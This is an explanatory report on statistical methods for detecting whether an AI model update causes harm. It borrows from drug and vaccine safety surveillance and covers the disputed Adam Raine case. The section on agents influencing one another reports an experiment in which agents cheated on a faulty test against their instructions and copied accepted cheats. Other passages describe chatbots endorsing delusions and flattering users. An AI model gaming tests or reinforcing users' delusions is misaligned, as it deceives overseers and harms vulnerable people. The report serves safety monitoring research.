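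Choosing the best-fitting increase after seeing the data makes high scores more likely by chance, so the threshold has to allow for that. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give exact critical values, which depend on how long the surveillance may last. If the lab plans to stop at 20 expected cases (20 days at 1% of traffic), the critical value is 3.63. A score of 5.1 is well above that, and 7 cases against 2 expected, a score of 3.8, would have been enough to raise an alarm. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to the whole 20 days, however often the lab checks the data.

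Monitoring for longer requires only a slightly higher alarm threshold. Raising the limit from 20 expected cases to 1,000 increases the critical value only to 4.32. Kulldorff and Silva argue that the final sample size matters much less in safety monitoring than in a clinical trial, since continuing is cheap once the system is running. Delay in detecting harm matters much more, because the public is already using the product.

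The method has a decent record, mostly in vaccines. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network of health insurers' records, has run weekly sequential tests since the mid-2000s. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 18 sequential vaccine studies from 2018 to 2024, of which 11 used some version of MaxSPRT. They found no such studies of other medicines. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes an earlier test on six years of records from about eight million insured people. MaxSPRT detected the known harms of four drugs out of five, and it raised no alarm for two negative controls, which are drugs that shouldn't cause the harm in question. The result is encouraging, but seven drugs are too few to estimate an error rate.

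### Why one case should not be enough

A test that runs continuously can raise an alarm after a single case if that case comes early enough. With the critical value of 3.63, one case is enough when the expected number of cases so far is below about 0.01. At 1% of traffic, that means any case in the first 14 minutes of the rollout would raise an alarm. Even if B were no worse than A, this would happen about 1% of the time, so the lab would use a fifth of its 5% false-alarm allowance in those 14 minutes.

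Kulldorff and Silva therefore require a minimum number of cases before the test can signal. Because this rules out the earliest false alarms, the critical value for the rest of the surveillance can be lower. These are their figures for a true doubling, with a limit of 20 expected cases:

| Minimum cases | Critical value | Chance of detecting the doubling | Average time to signal, in expected cases |
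|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.63 | 92.1% | 6.96 |
| 3 | 3.29 | 93.6% | 6.62 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 94.8% | 6.57 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 95.7% | 6.96 |

Requiring three or six cases before the test can raise an alarm makes it more sensitive and slightly faster. For larger increases, a high minimum delays detection, so Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum between 3 and 6. In the running example, the lab would detect the doubling after an average of 6.6 days at 1% of traffic, by which time B would have injured about seven more people than A. These figures assume that the lab finds every case and knows A's rate exactly.

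The minimum applies only to the statistical alarm, and staff should still read individual reports.

### Tests that stay valid at any time

To use MaxSPRT, an analyst must calculate the critical value beforehand from the number of looks at the data and the expected sample size at each one, according to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022). A lab may not know these numbers in advance, because it might double B's share of traffic on Tuesday and halve it on Thursday.

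Anytime-valid tests don't need such a plan. They use e-values, which can be understood as a bettor's wealth. The lab starts with $1 and bets against the claim that B is no worse than A, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. In 1939, Jean Ville proved that a bettor in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So if the lab raises the alarm when its wealth reaches $20, its chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, whether it checks once a month or after every case.

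Suppose the lab randomly assigns equal numbers of users to A and B. If the versions are equally safe, each new case is equally likely to come from either group. If B doubles the harm, two-thirds of the cases will come from B. To bet on a doubling, the lab multiplies its wealth by 4/3 (that is, 2/3 ÷ 1/2) for each case under B, and by 2/3 (1/3 ÷ 1/2) for each case under A. The bet is fair because the average of 4/3 and 2/3 is 1. After 28 cases under B and 12 under A, the wealth is

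(4/3)²⁸ × (2/3)¹² = 24,

so the lab raises the alarm.

The traffic shares needn't be equal or constant. If B has 10% of the traffic when a case occurs, a case under B multiplies the wealth by 1.82 and a case under A multiplies it by 0.91. The lab only has to set the odds before it sees the case. Wald's original test also fixes its alternative in advance, so its likelihood ratio is an e-value. The maximised version fits its alternative to the observed data, which is why it needs special critical values.

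This flexibility can reduce the chance of detecting a real effect. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a two-arm trial with 20 planned looks. A conventional design tuned for those looks detected a real effect 86% of the time, compared with 72% for e-values. Under continuous monitoring, e-values did better. Sokolova and Sokolov also warn that a bet tuned for the wrong size of effect can perform badly. If the lab in the example bet on a tenfold increase and the harm had only doubled, its wealth would usually shrink as cases accumulated, and it might never raise the alarm. A sensible compromise is to split the initial $1 among several bets, such as on increases of 50%, 100% and 400%, and add up the winnings.

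*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) applies the same approach to canary tests by comparing counts of events, such as software errors, between randomly assigned groups. Lindon and colleagues extend it to whole distributions, because problems at the extremes can fail to show up in an average. At Netflix, the average wait for a video to start could stay the same while a few users waited far longer. Similarly, an AI lab might find that B leaves average daily use unchanged but greatly increases the number of people who talk to it for ten hours.

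Sequential tests can also use imperfect labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to label a large sample and people to label a small one, then corrects the large sample's estimate using the small one. Suppose the model labels 2.4% of replies in the large sample as bad. In the small sample, it labels 2.0% as bad, while human reviewers label 1.5%. The model's rate is 0.5 percentage points too high there, so the corrected estimate is 2.4% − 0.5% = 1.9%. The false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the model's labels are, although less accurate labels make the test slower. The method suits precursors that appear in 1 in 1,000 conversations better than severe harms, because the small sample would hardly ever contain a severe case.

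### Watching hundreds of harms

A lab that tracks 300 kinds of harm, each with its own 5% test, should expect about 15 false alarms for every update that changes nothing. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 300, which raises the e-value threshold from 20 to 6,000. A doubling in the rate of a harm then takes about three times as long to detect, because the e-value grows by multiplication and ln 6,000 is about three times ln 20.

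The lab could divide the allowance unequally, reserving half for the ten most severe harms and splitting the rest among the other 290. Each of the ten would then have a threshold of 400, and each of the others would have a threshold of 11,600. This seems right to me only if the lab can rank harms by severity before the rollout, which it surely can for deaths and mass deletions.

Alternatively, the lab can accept some false alarms as long as they make up a small share of all alarms, which statisticians call controlling the false discovery rate. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend two methods for this, e-BH and SAFFRON. With e-BH, a lab testing for 300 harms can keep the expected share of false alarms below 10% by flagging the largest group of k harms whose e-values are all at least 3,000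 ÷ k. Suppose the three highest e-values are 1,800, 1,300 and 1,050, and the rest are below 50. None reaches the 3,000 needed to flag a single harm alone, but all three exceed 1,000, so the lab flags all three harms. SAFFRON is designed for tests that arrive one after another, as they would with a series of updates. The paper is about diagnostic and other predictive models in medicine, and it cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

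Harms also overlap, since a conversation that reinforces a delusion may also show emotional dependence. Hankin and Bartroff (2024) note in *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* that, in the worst case, overlap can multiply the false discovery rate of the standard Benjamini–Hochberg method by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of harms. For 300 harms the multiplier is 6.3, so a target of 5% could become 31%. They developed sequential methods that keep to the target however much the harms overlap, and applied them to British Yellow Card data. In simulations, these methods needed 45% to 65% fewer observations on average than tests with a fixed sample size.

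A lab can also combine evidence from related harms. The Sentinel Initiative's *Self Control TreeScan Data Mining for Vaccine Adverse Events* describes a method that arranges diagnoses in a tree, tests branches as well as individual diagnoses, and adjusts for the number of tests. A lab could arrange the harms it tracks in the same way, so that small increases in several kinds of delusion would add up to one visible increase.

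### Designing the rollout

The tests on one version so far have relied on a known expected number of cases. Taking that number from past data is risky. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* reports that comparisons with historical rates wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of outcomes that the vaccines didn't cause. The Vaccine Safety Datalink had similar trouble early on. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, its developers tried their system on an old whooping cough vaccine, expecting it to show a higher risk of seizures than its replacement. The system showed a lower risk because recorded seizure rates had changed over time, probably because data collection had improved.

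A randomised holdback group avoids false alarms caused by news stories, school holidays and changes to the classifier, because these affect users of the old and new versions on the same days. The lab should randomly assign users rather than conversations, because someone who moved between versions could carry a delusion from one to the other. It should also move users to the new version in random order rather than starting with paying customers.

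The size of the groups follows from a standard formula. For rates r_A and r_B, a one-sided 5% test and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), each group needs approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (r_A + r_B) ÷ (r_B − r_A)²

conversations. With rates of 1 and 2 in a million, that is 6.18 × 3 million, or about 18.5 million. The lab would then expect about 19 cases under A and 37 under B. The result is very sensitive to the size of the increase. A rise from 1 to 1.2 in a million would require about 340 million conversations per group, while a tenfold rise would require fewer than a million.

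If the lab finds only 1% of cases, both rates fall by a factor of 100, so each group must be 100 times as large, or about 1.85 billion conversations. The table converts group sizes into days at 100 million conversations a day. The middle column uses the 6% reporting rate from earlier.

| Share of traffic in each group | Every case found | 6% found | 1% found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.5 days | 309 days | 5 years |
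| 5% | 3.7 days | 62 days | 1 year |
| 10% | 1.9 days | 31 days | 6 months |
| 50% | 9 hours | 6 days | 37 days |

These figures are for a single test at the end. The e-value bet described above needs roughly 55 cases on average to detect a doubling, or about 18 million conversations per group, so it takes about as long as the single test. It can stop much earlier when the harm is worse, but an unlucky run can last much longer.

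In every row, B injures the same number of additional people, compared with A, before the test is complete, because detection depends on the number of conversations and not on the number of days. That number is about 19 if the lab finds every case, 310 if it finds 6% and 1,850 if it finds 1%. A slow rollout still helps because everything other than detection takes time, and B injures fewer people during that time. If staff need two days to investigate an alarm, B injures about 100 additional people in those two days at 50% of traffic, but only 2 at 1%. Finding more cases reduces the additional injuries at every rollout speed.

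The lab can also improve on equal groups by giving B 1% of the traffic and comparing it with all the rest. About 9 million conversations on B are then enough, which takes 9 days and leads to about 9 additional injuries, but the lab has to search for cases across all of its traffic. If B has 99% of the traffic and the holdback group has 1%, the test takes about 10 days and results in almost 1,000 additional injuries. Testing early in the rollout therefore causes far fewer injuries, and a late holdback group is mainly useful for harms that the early stages couldn't have shown.

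### Harms that arrive late

A typical staged rollout might take two weeks. If a delusion takes six weeks to develop, the lab will finish the rollout before any difference appears. If it then moves the holdback group to B, it will have nothing to compare B with. Gandhi and colleagues give this kind of delay as one reason rapid sequential testing has been used for vaccines, whose side effects mostly appear within a known period, but not for drugs that may damage the kidneys years later.

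In MaxSPRT, the analyst handles a known delay by counting cases within a fixed period after each exposure. Someone who starts on B today enters the analysis only when that period ends. For a lab, this means keeping a holdback group for months. A larger group is worth having because it reduces the days of data needed. If the lab finds 6% of cases, it needs about 170 days of data to detect a doubling with a 1% holdback group, and about 35 days with a 5% group.

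A lab that updates its model every ten weeks will have released version C before it finishes evaluating version B. It could keep some users on version A throughout, but they would miss any safety improvements, and the comparison would measure the combined effect of B and C. It could instead hold back a separate group of users for each update, but these groups would be smaller. I don't see a way to avoid this trade-off other than updating less often.

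Late information also changes old counts. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume that data used in an earlier test won't change. This assumption fails whenever a relative reports a case from last month or an improved classifier relabels old conversations. Vaccine researchers have often waited 12 weeks for records to become nearly complete, although during the COVID-19 pandemic some estimated the missing cases instead. A lab could count each case in both groups on the day it confirms the case, and leave earlier totals unchanged.

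### Harms that come in clusters

All the calculations above treat cases as independent, but real cases often aren't. One distressed user may have ten harmful conversations, or a faulty tool may delete files for every customer of one company on the same afternoon.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) shows how much it can matter when events are not independent. It uses California data on disengagements, in which a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode. If disengagements were independent, the variance of the monthly counts would roughly equal their mean, after allowing for mileage and trend. The variance was twice the mean for Waymo and three times the mean for Pony AI. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to be falling, but the trend was indistinguishable from zero after correcting for the extra variance.

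If the variance of a lab's counts is twice what it would be if conversations were independent, a single 5% test has a false-alarm rate of about 12%; if it is three times as large, the rate is about 17%. To restore both the 5% rate and the 80% power, the lab would need two or three times as many conversations, respectively. Counting affected users instead of conversations removes some of the extra variance. The lab can measure the effect of the rest by randomly splitting version A's users into two groups and using its whole alarm system to compare them. Both groups have the same model, so every alarm is false.

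### Agents that influence one another

Agents pose a harder problem because they can read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that contained a faulty test. An agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone and 94% of the time when it worked in a team and could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

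Rejecting cheats didn't reliably stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat later cheated too. Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Three rounds later, 30% of the agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Over the whole experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

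This causes three problems for a lab comparing two versions. First, cases come in large clusters, since one cheat can lead to dozens. Second, agents in the holdback group, which runs A, may copy what agents on B have done in a shared code repository, which raises A's rate and shrinks the difference. If B causes 2 harms per million conversations and its influence raises A's rate from 1 to 1.5, the lab would need about 87 million conversations per group instead of 18.5 million. Third, a small rollout may look safer than a full one. At 1% of traffic, an agent on B seldom works with another agent on B, but after the full rollout every agent it works with is also on B.

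One remedy is to assign everyone in a company or team to the same version, so that agents on A and B don't interact. This also lets the lab see how agents on B behave together. But it leaves the lab with far fewer independent units, and a few large customers could dominate the result.

It isn't clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. An update could make a model more or less likely to copy a cheat, and a lab that tested each agent alone would probably not notice.

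## How can a lab tell whether the update caused the harm?

A sequential test raises an alarm when version B has more cases than chance would easily explain. But if the lab didn't randomise the comparison, something other than the update may have caused the extra cases. Attributing a single case to the update is even harder, because it might have happened anyway.

### How drug safety judges a single case

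Someone assessing a suspected side effect asks whether the timing fits and whether anything else could explain the event. They also ask whether the patient recovered after stopping the drug (dechallenge) and whether the event came back when the patient took it again (rechallenge). A positive rechallenge is especially persuasive because a coincidence is unlikely to happen twice. On the scale in *Pharmacovigilance of antimalarial treatment in Africa*, a case is "definitely related" only if a rechallenge was positive.

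By 2008, researchers had developed at least 34 methods for combining the answers. One of the two best known is the WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. It defines the categories but leaves the weighing of evidence to the assessor:

- **Certain:** the timing is plausible, no disease or other drug explains the event, it subsided plausibly after withdrawal, and it is a recognised or clearly defined kind of reaction. Assessors also want a positive rechallenge where one is necessary.
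- **Probable:** the timing is reasonable, other explanations are unlikely, and the patient improved after withdrawal.
- **Possible:** the timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event.
- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible.

Two further categories cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody can assess.

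The other is the Naranjo scale, published in 1981, which uses points. The table shows how it applies to the invented man from the model case report, who was admitted with psychosis 25 days after moving to version B. In this example, he recovers in hospital, where he has no access to the chatbot.

| Question | Yes | No | His score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
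| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the drug stopped? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the drug restarted? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Could other causes explain it on their own? | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Was the drug in the blood at toxic levels? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 (unclear) |
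| Has the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The man scores 3, so his case is possible. Without the job loss and poor sleep, he would have scored 6, making his case probable. The answer about other causes can change the total by three points, more than almost any other answer.

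A chatbot case can rarely be rated "definite". Without a rechallenge, a placebo or a blood test, it can reach the required 9 points only with full marks on everything else.

Assessors often disagree about such cases. Arimone and colleagues (2005) asked five senior experts to judge 150 drug-event pairs without a points system. Their kappa was only 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Naranjo scale, a points system, was meant to fix this disagreement. In its original study, pairs of raters agreed on 38% to 63% of cases when they used the category names alone, and on 83% to 92% with the points.

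The questions that need judgement are still difficult. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, compared AI-assisted scores with expert scores for 1,562 pairs of drug and event. The final categories matched 79% of the time. On the question about other possible causes, the scores matched 85% of the time, but most pairs got the same answer, so chance alone would produce many matches. Kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.27. Their system also classes every psychiatric disorder as a subjective symptom, so the man in the example would lose his point for objective evidence.

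Missing information is another problem. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026), experts scored 723 reports from the FDA's database. They gave 99% of the reports 0 points for timing because the treatment dates were missing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often gave 2 points, inferring from context that the timing was plausible. This was one reason its final causality categories matched the experts' only 45% of the time.

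### What a lab can do differently

A lab's records show when each user moved to version B. The date the illness began is harder to establish, because a family may remember it only roughly.

Recovery after someone stops using a chatbot is weaker evidence that it caused the harm than recovery after someone stops taking a drug. People who stop using a chatbot during a crisis often do so because they have gone to hospital, where they also get medication, sleep and company. Dose is also harder to interpret, because a doctor usually decides how many pills a patient takes, but chatbot users choose their own hours, and heavy use may be a result of the illness.

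It would be indefensible to give a recovering patient the model version that may have made him ill. But a lab, unlike any drug company, can rerun the same conversation on the model without involving the patient.

### Replaying the conversation

Suppose version B told the man he had been chosen for a secret mission. The lab cuts the conversation off just before that reply and restores the system prompt, memory and tools from that day. It then generates 1,000 new replies with each version, and reviewers who don't know which version wrote them count the ones that endorse the delusion.

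| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Replies that endorse the delusion | 12 | 48 |
| Rate | 1.2% | 4.8% |

The difference is 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 5.1. B is four times as likely as A to endorse the delusion at this point in the conversation (interval 2.1 to 7.5). For every 48 such replies B produces, about 36 are more than A would have produced. The lab can therefore be fairly confident that the update made this reply more likely.

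Whether the reply caused the psychosis is a separate question. He might have become just as ill after a sensible answer, or he might already have been certain of his mission before he asked. Causation is much easier to establish for an agent, because a command that deletes a database clearly causes the loss.

The choice of conversations can also bias the test. The lab should leave the original reply out of the count, because that reply is the reason it picked the conversation. It should also replay cases that arose under A as well as under B. Suppose the two versions are equally dangerous overall but fail in different conversations. If the lab replays only the conversations that went wrong under B, B will look more dangerous, and the lab will conclude that the update increased the risk when it only changed which users were at risk.

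A lab can also check its replay method by replaying B's conversations through B itself, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4 in their study of deployment simulation. The model and the conversations are the same, so any systematic gap between the replayed rate and the real one comes from the replay set-up. If the replay doesn't reproduce B's real behaviour, the lab shouldn't put much trust in a comparison with A.

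The lab also has to keep its old versions in working order. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no change at that time for developers using the model through its API. Willison (2025) noted that, in March 2025, the name developers used to access ChatGPT's current model tended to switch to a different version without warning. A researcher outside the lab who replayed a conversation a month later might have been testing a different version.

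#### Harm that builds up over weeks

Like deployment simulation, replaying one reply can miss harm that builds slowly. If B has been flattering the man for three weeks, A may well keep flattering him. The two versions will then look similar at the last message, although A might never have led him to that point.

Differences too small to detect in replays can also add up over many replies. Suppose A endorses a delusion in 2% of replies and B in 3%. With 1,000 replays each, the lab would expect 20 cases from A and 30 from B, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over 500 real replies, the man would get about 15 endorsements from B instead of 10 from A, and each could make the next one likelier. In an example from OpenAI, ChatGPT points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

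A lab can get closer to an answer by replaying the conversation from a point before the update, with another model playing the user for several hundred turns. OpenAI reports developing evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. But the simulated user's messages are a guess at how a real person would have responded to different replies, and the result depends more on that guess with every turn.

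### Comparing groups of users

A randomised holdback comparison avoids this problem because it counts injuries among real people, however long the injuries took to develop. If the lab in the running example finds twice the rate of harm under B, it can conclude that the update causes about half of the cases under B, but not which ones. The lab therefore also needs replays, which give evidence about individual conversations.

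The lab should compare everyone it assigned to B with everyone it assigned to A, including people who stopped using the product. If B upsets some users so badly that they leave, comparing only the remaining users would make B look safer than it is.

Often there is no holdback group, and the lab can only compare the weeks before the update with the weeks after it. Several things can then look like an effect of the update:

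- **News coverage.** Besides prompting more reports, a story about chatbots and suicide may lead curious users to test the chatbot with invented crises.
- **Season.** In many countries, suicides peak in spring or early summer, so they would tend to rise after a March update even if the update were harmless.
- **New users.** Suppose vulnerable people have 10 severe harms per million conversations and everyone else has 0.5. If vulnerable people's share of conversations grows from 5% to 15%, the overall rate rises from 0.98 to 1.93 per million. That is almost exactly the doubling in the running example, without any change to the model.
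- **Other product changes.** In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o and also let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the two.

The lab can separate the effects of simultaneous changes if it plans ahead and randomly gives some users only the new model, some only the new memory, some both and some neither. It can also check whether its users have changed by looking at the first message from each new account, which the person writes before version B has replied to them. If distress rises as much in those messages as in the rest of the traffic, the update is probably not the main cause.

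#### How much rates change without a new model

Before-and-after comparisons are less convincing when rates vary between releases, as they seem to in OpenAI's data. Williams and colleagues compared the week-to-week variation in misbehaviour rates within a deployment with the changes from one deployment to the next. In the median category, the variation within a deployment was larger, so a lab that saw a typical difference after an update would have little reason to blame the update. But in the categories that varied most, above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger.

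Part of the variation within a deployment may be the effect of updates, because OpenAI edited system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, and such edits are model updates too. Chance probably contributes as well. The GPT-5 sample was about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks. At the measured rate of 5.6 per 100,000, unsafe help with self-harm would have appeared less than once in an average week, so its weekly rate was bound to fluctuate.

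A lab can still compare the change after an update with this variation. If delusion reports usually change by a factor of 1.5 from one week to the next, a 1.5-fold rise after an update is unremarkable, but the lab should urgently investigate a fivefold rise.

### Using each person as their own control

When no good comparison group exists, vaccine researchers can use a self-controlled case series, a method the statistician Paddy Farrington introduced in 1995. They study only people who had the event and check whether it happened unusually often soon after vaccination. Because they compare each person with themselves at another time, differences in sex, genes or medical history can't distort the result.

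For an AI lab, the equivalent is to compare each user's time on A with the same user's time on B. Suppose the lab follows people for 90 days before they move to B and 30 days after, and 90 of them have a crisis. If the update makes no difference, about a quarter of the crises, 22 or 23, should fall in the last 30 days. The lab finds 36, with 54 before the switch. The rate ratio is

(36 ÷ 30) ÷ (54 ÷ 90) = 2.0,

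with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 3.0. The lab doesn't need to know who has a history of psychosis.

The method works only if the users moved to B on different dates. If they all moved on the same day, a news story that week would affect every one of them, and the lab would be back to an ordinary before-and-after comparison. A staged rollout over several months would solve this.

It is also unsuitable for some of the worst harms. Someone who dies while using A never moves to B. If the lab studies only people who reached B, every death in its data will come after the switch, and B will look lethal even if it is harmless. Slow illnesses also bias the comparison against B, because B always comes later. A person whose delusions have been growing since January will be worse in March than in February whichever version he uses.

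Self-controlled comparisons are better suited to sudden harms, such as an agent deleting files. A lab could switch a company's agents between versions A and B on randomly chosen days and compare the number of destructive commands. Neither version would always come last, but code written by one version might still affect the other.

### The case of Adam Raine

Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT are unusually well documented, but most of the public detail comes from his parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), which no court had tested when it was filed. According to the complaint, Raine began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and first mentioned suicide to it that December, earlier than the March date in the New York Times account. He died on April 11, 2025, aged 16.

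ChatGPT's model changed during those months. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* reports that the March 27 update replaced a version from January 29. If the complaint's dates are right, Raine talked to at least three versions of GPT-4o. HH, the notoriously flattering version, came out 13 days after he died, so it can't have contributed to his death.

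His parents' lawyers do blame a change, but a different one. A sheet promoting their amended complaint, also titled *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm in its Model Spec on February 12, 2025. It then gives these figures for Raine's use:

| Month in 2025 | Chats per day | Share with self-harm language |
|---|---|---|
| January | A few dozen | 1.6% |
| March | 200 | 11% |
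| April | 300 | 17% |

This is a before-and-after comparison in one person, with all the weaknesses described above. Raine may have been getting worse for other reasons and talking to ChatGPT more as a result. A new edition of the Model Spec also doesn't change a deployed model until OpenAI trains or instructs the model differently, and no source here links February 12 to a new version of GPT-4o. The content of the change is also disputed. The new edition left self-harm off a list of disallowed content, but *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) points out that it still told the model elsewhere not to encourage or enable self-harm.

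The figures are also hard to reconcile with the original complaint. In April, 17% of 300 chats a day would be about 51. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged just over 20 messages a week by then, up from two or three a week in December. The lawyers were presumably counting different things, and a lab would need to use one definition to compare any two months.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's arguments that Raine had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The complaint quotes Raine as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out a contribution from ChatGPT. Neither do the referrals, because a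 chatbot can repeatedly direct someone to help and still give dangerous replies in between.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Raine used ChatGPT and died by suicide on April 11, 2025 | Not in dispute |
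| OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4o on January 29 and March 27 | Established |
| Self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17% of his chats | Alleged by the family's lawyers |
| ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times | Asserted by OpenAI |
| ChatGPT caused his death | Alleged by the family, denied by OpenAI |
| A particular update made the harmful replies likelier | Not established |

The case would probably score 2 on the Naranjo scale: two points for timing, one for a confirmed outcome, and minus one for other possible causes. A score of 2 means "possible", and almost any suicide after heavy chatbot use would fall in that category. Because the person died, no one can check whether they would have recovered after withdrawal or whether the harm would have returned on re-exposure (rechallenge).

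OpenAI could learn more by replaying the conversations. For example, the complaint alleges that on March 27 ChatGPT advised Raine not to confide in his mother. OpenAI could restore the conversation and his memory settings as they were just before that reply, then generate the next reply 1,000 times with each version he had used. If the January version gave such advice as often as the March one, the March update would not explain the reply. To study the influence of the earlier months of conversation, OpenAI would have to start from the autumn of 2024 and simulate Raine's side, which would be much more speculative.

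Even a clear result might not decide the lawsuit. A lab choosing between two versions needs to know which is more dangerous, while the Raines argue that the product was defective. If every version would have given the same advice, the product might still have been defective even though no update caused the harm.

The courts may take years to establish the facts. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Lawyers for the families who requested this had argued that their cases involved the same product "(and even version)". A lab needs a much narrower meaning of "version" when one name covers several updates. In July, a judge was still planning how the litigation would proceed, and lawyers expected at least 50 lawsuits in total, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm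 claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

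## On what evidence have drugs and vaccines been withdrawn?

Drug regulators and companies often act on evidence too weak to settle a lawsuit. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched for every prescription medicine withdrawn over side effects since 1950. They recorded the best evidence available before each medicine was first withdrawn.

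| Best evidence before withdrawal | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports and similar evidence | 330 | 71% |
| Reasoning from biology or animal studies | 56 | 12% |
| Cohort and other non-randomised studies | 43 | 9% |
| Randomised trials | 27 | 6% |
| Systematic reviews | 6 | 1% |

The grading system's top category also includes case-control studies. Withdrawals have come to rely less on case reports, which were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, 64% of those launched in the 1990s, and 35% of the 26 launched from 2000 to 2008.

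Action was usually slow. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first published report of the side effect was 4 years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal was 3 years. In Onakpoya and colleagues' data, reports appeared sooner for newer drugs, but the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten. Some of the apparent speed-up must be an artefact, because the data end in 2013 and so include a drug launched in 2005 only if it was withdrawn within eight years.

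Countries also reached different decisions. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Withdrawals were least common in Africa, where many countries have little capacity to monitor drugs. But Onakpoya and colleagues didn't know where each drug had been on sale, so some of the 179 may have been sold in only one country.

These figures cover only withdrawn products, so they can't show how often case reports raised a false alarm about a drug that stayed on sale. The histories of individual products are more useful for judging when a handful of reports is enough.

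### RotaShield: 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction

On August 31, 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, Wyeth's vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Rotavirus then caused about 50,000 hospital admissions and 20 deaths a year in the United States, and about 600,000 deaths a year worldwide. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published these figures in July 1999 in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*.

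Intussusception is a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine folds into another. In trials before approval, it occurred in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants in the control groups. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Wyeth listed the condition on the package insert as a possible side effect, and CDC's advisers asked for monitoring. The higher rate among vaccinated infants may have been partly due to chance. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, all five cases followed a second or third dose, whereas the risk later turned out to be greatest after the first. At the risk researchers eventually estimated, the vaccine should have caused only one or two cases in trials of this size.

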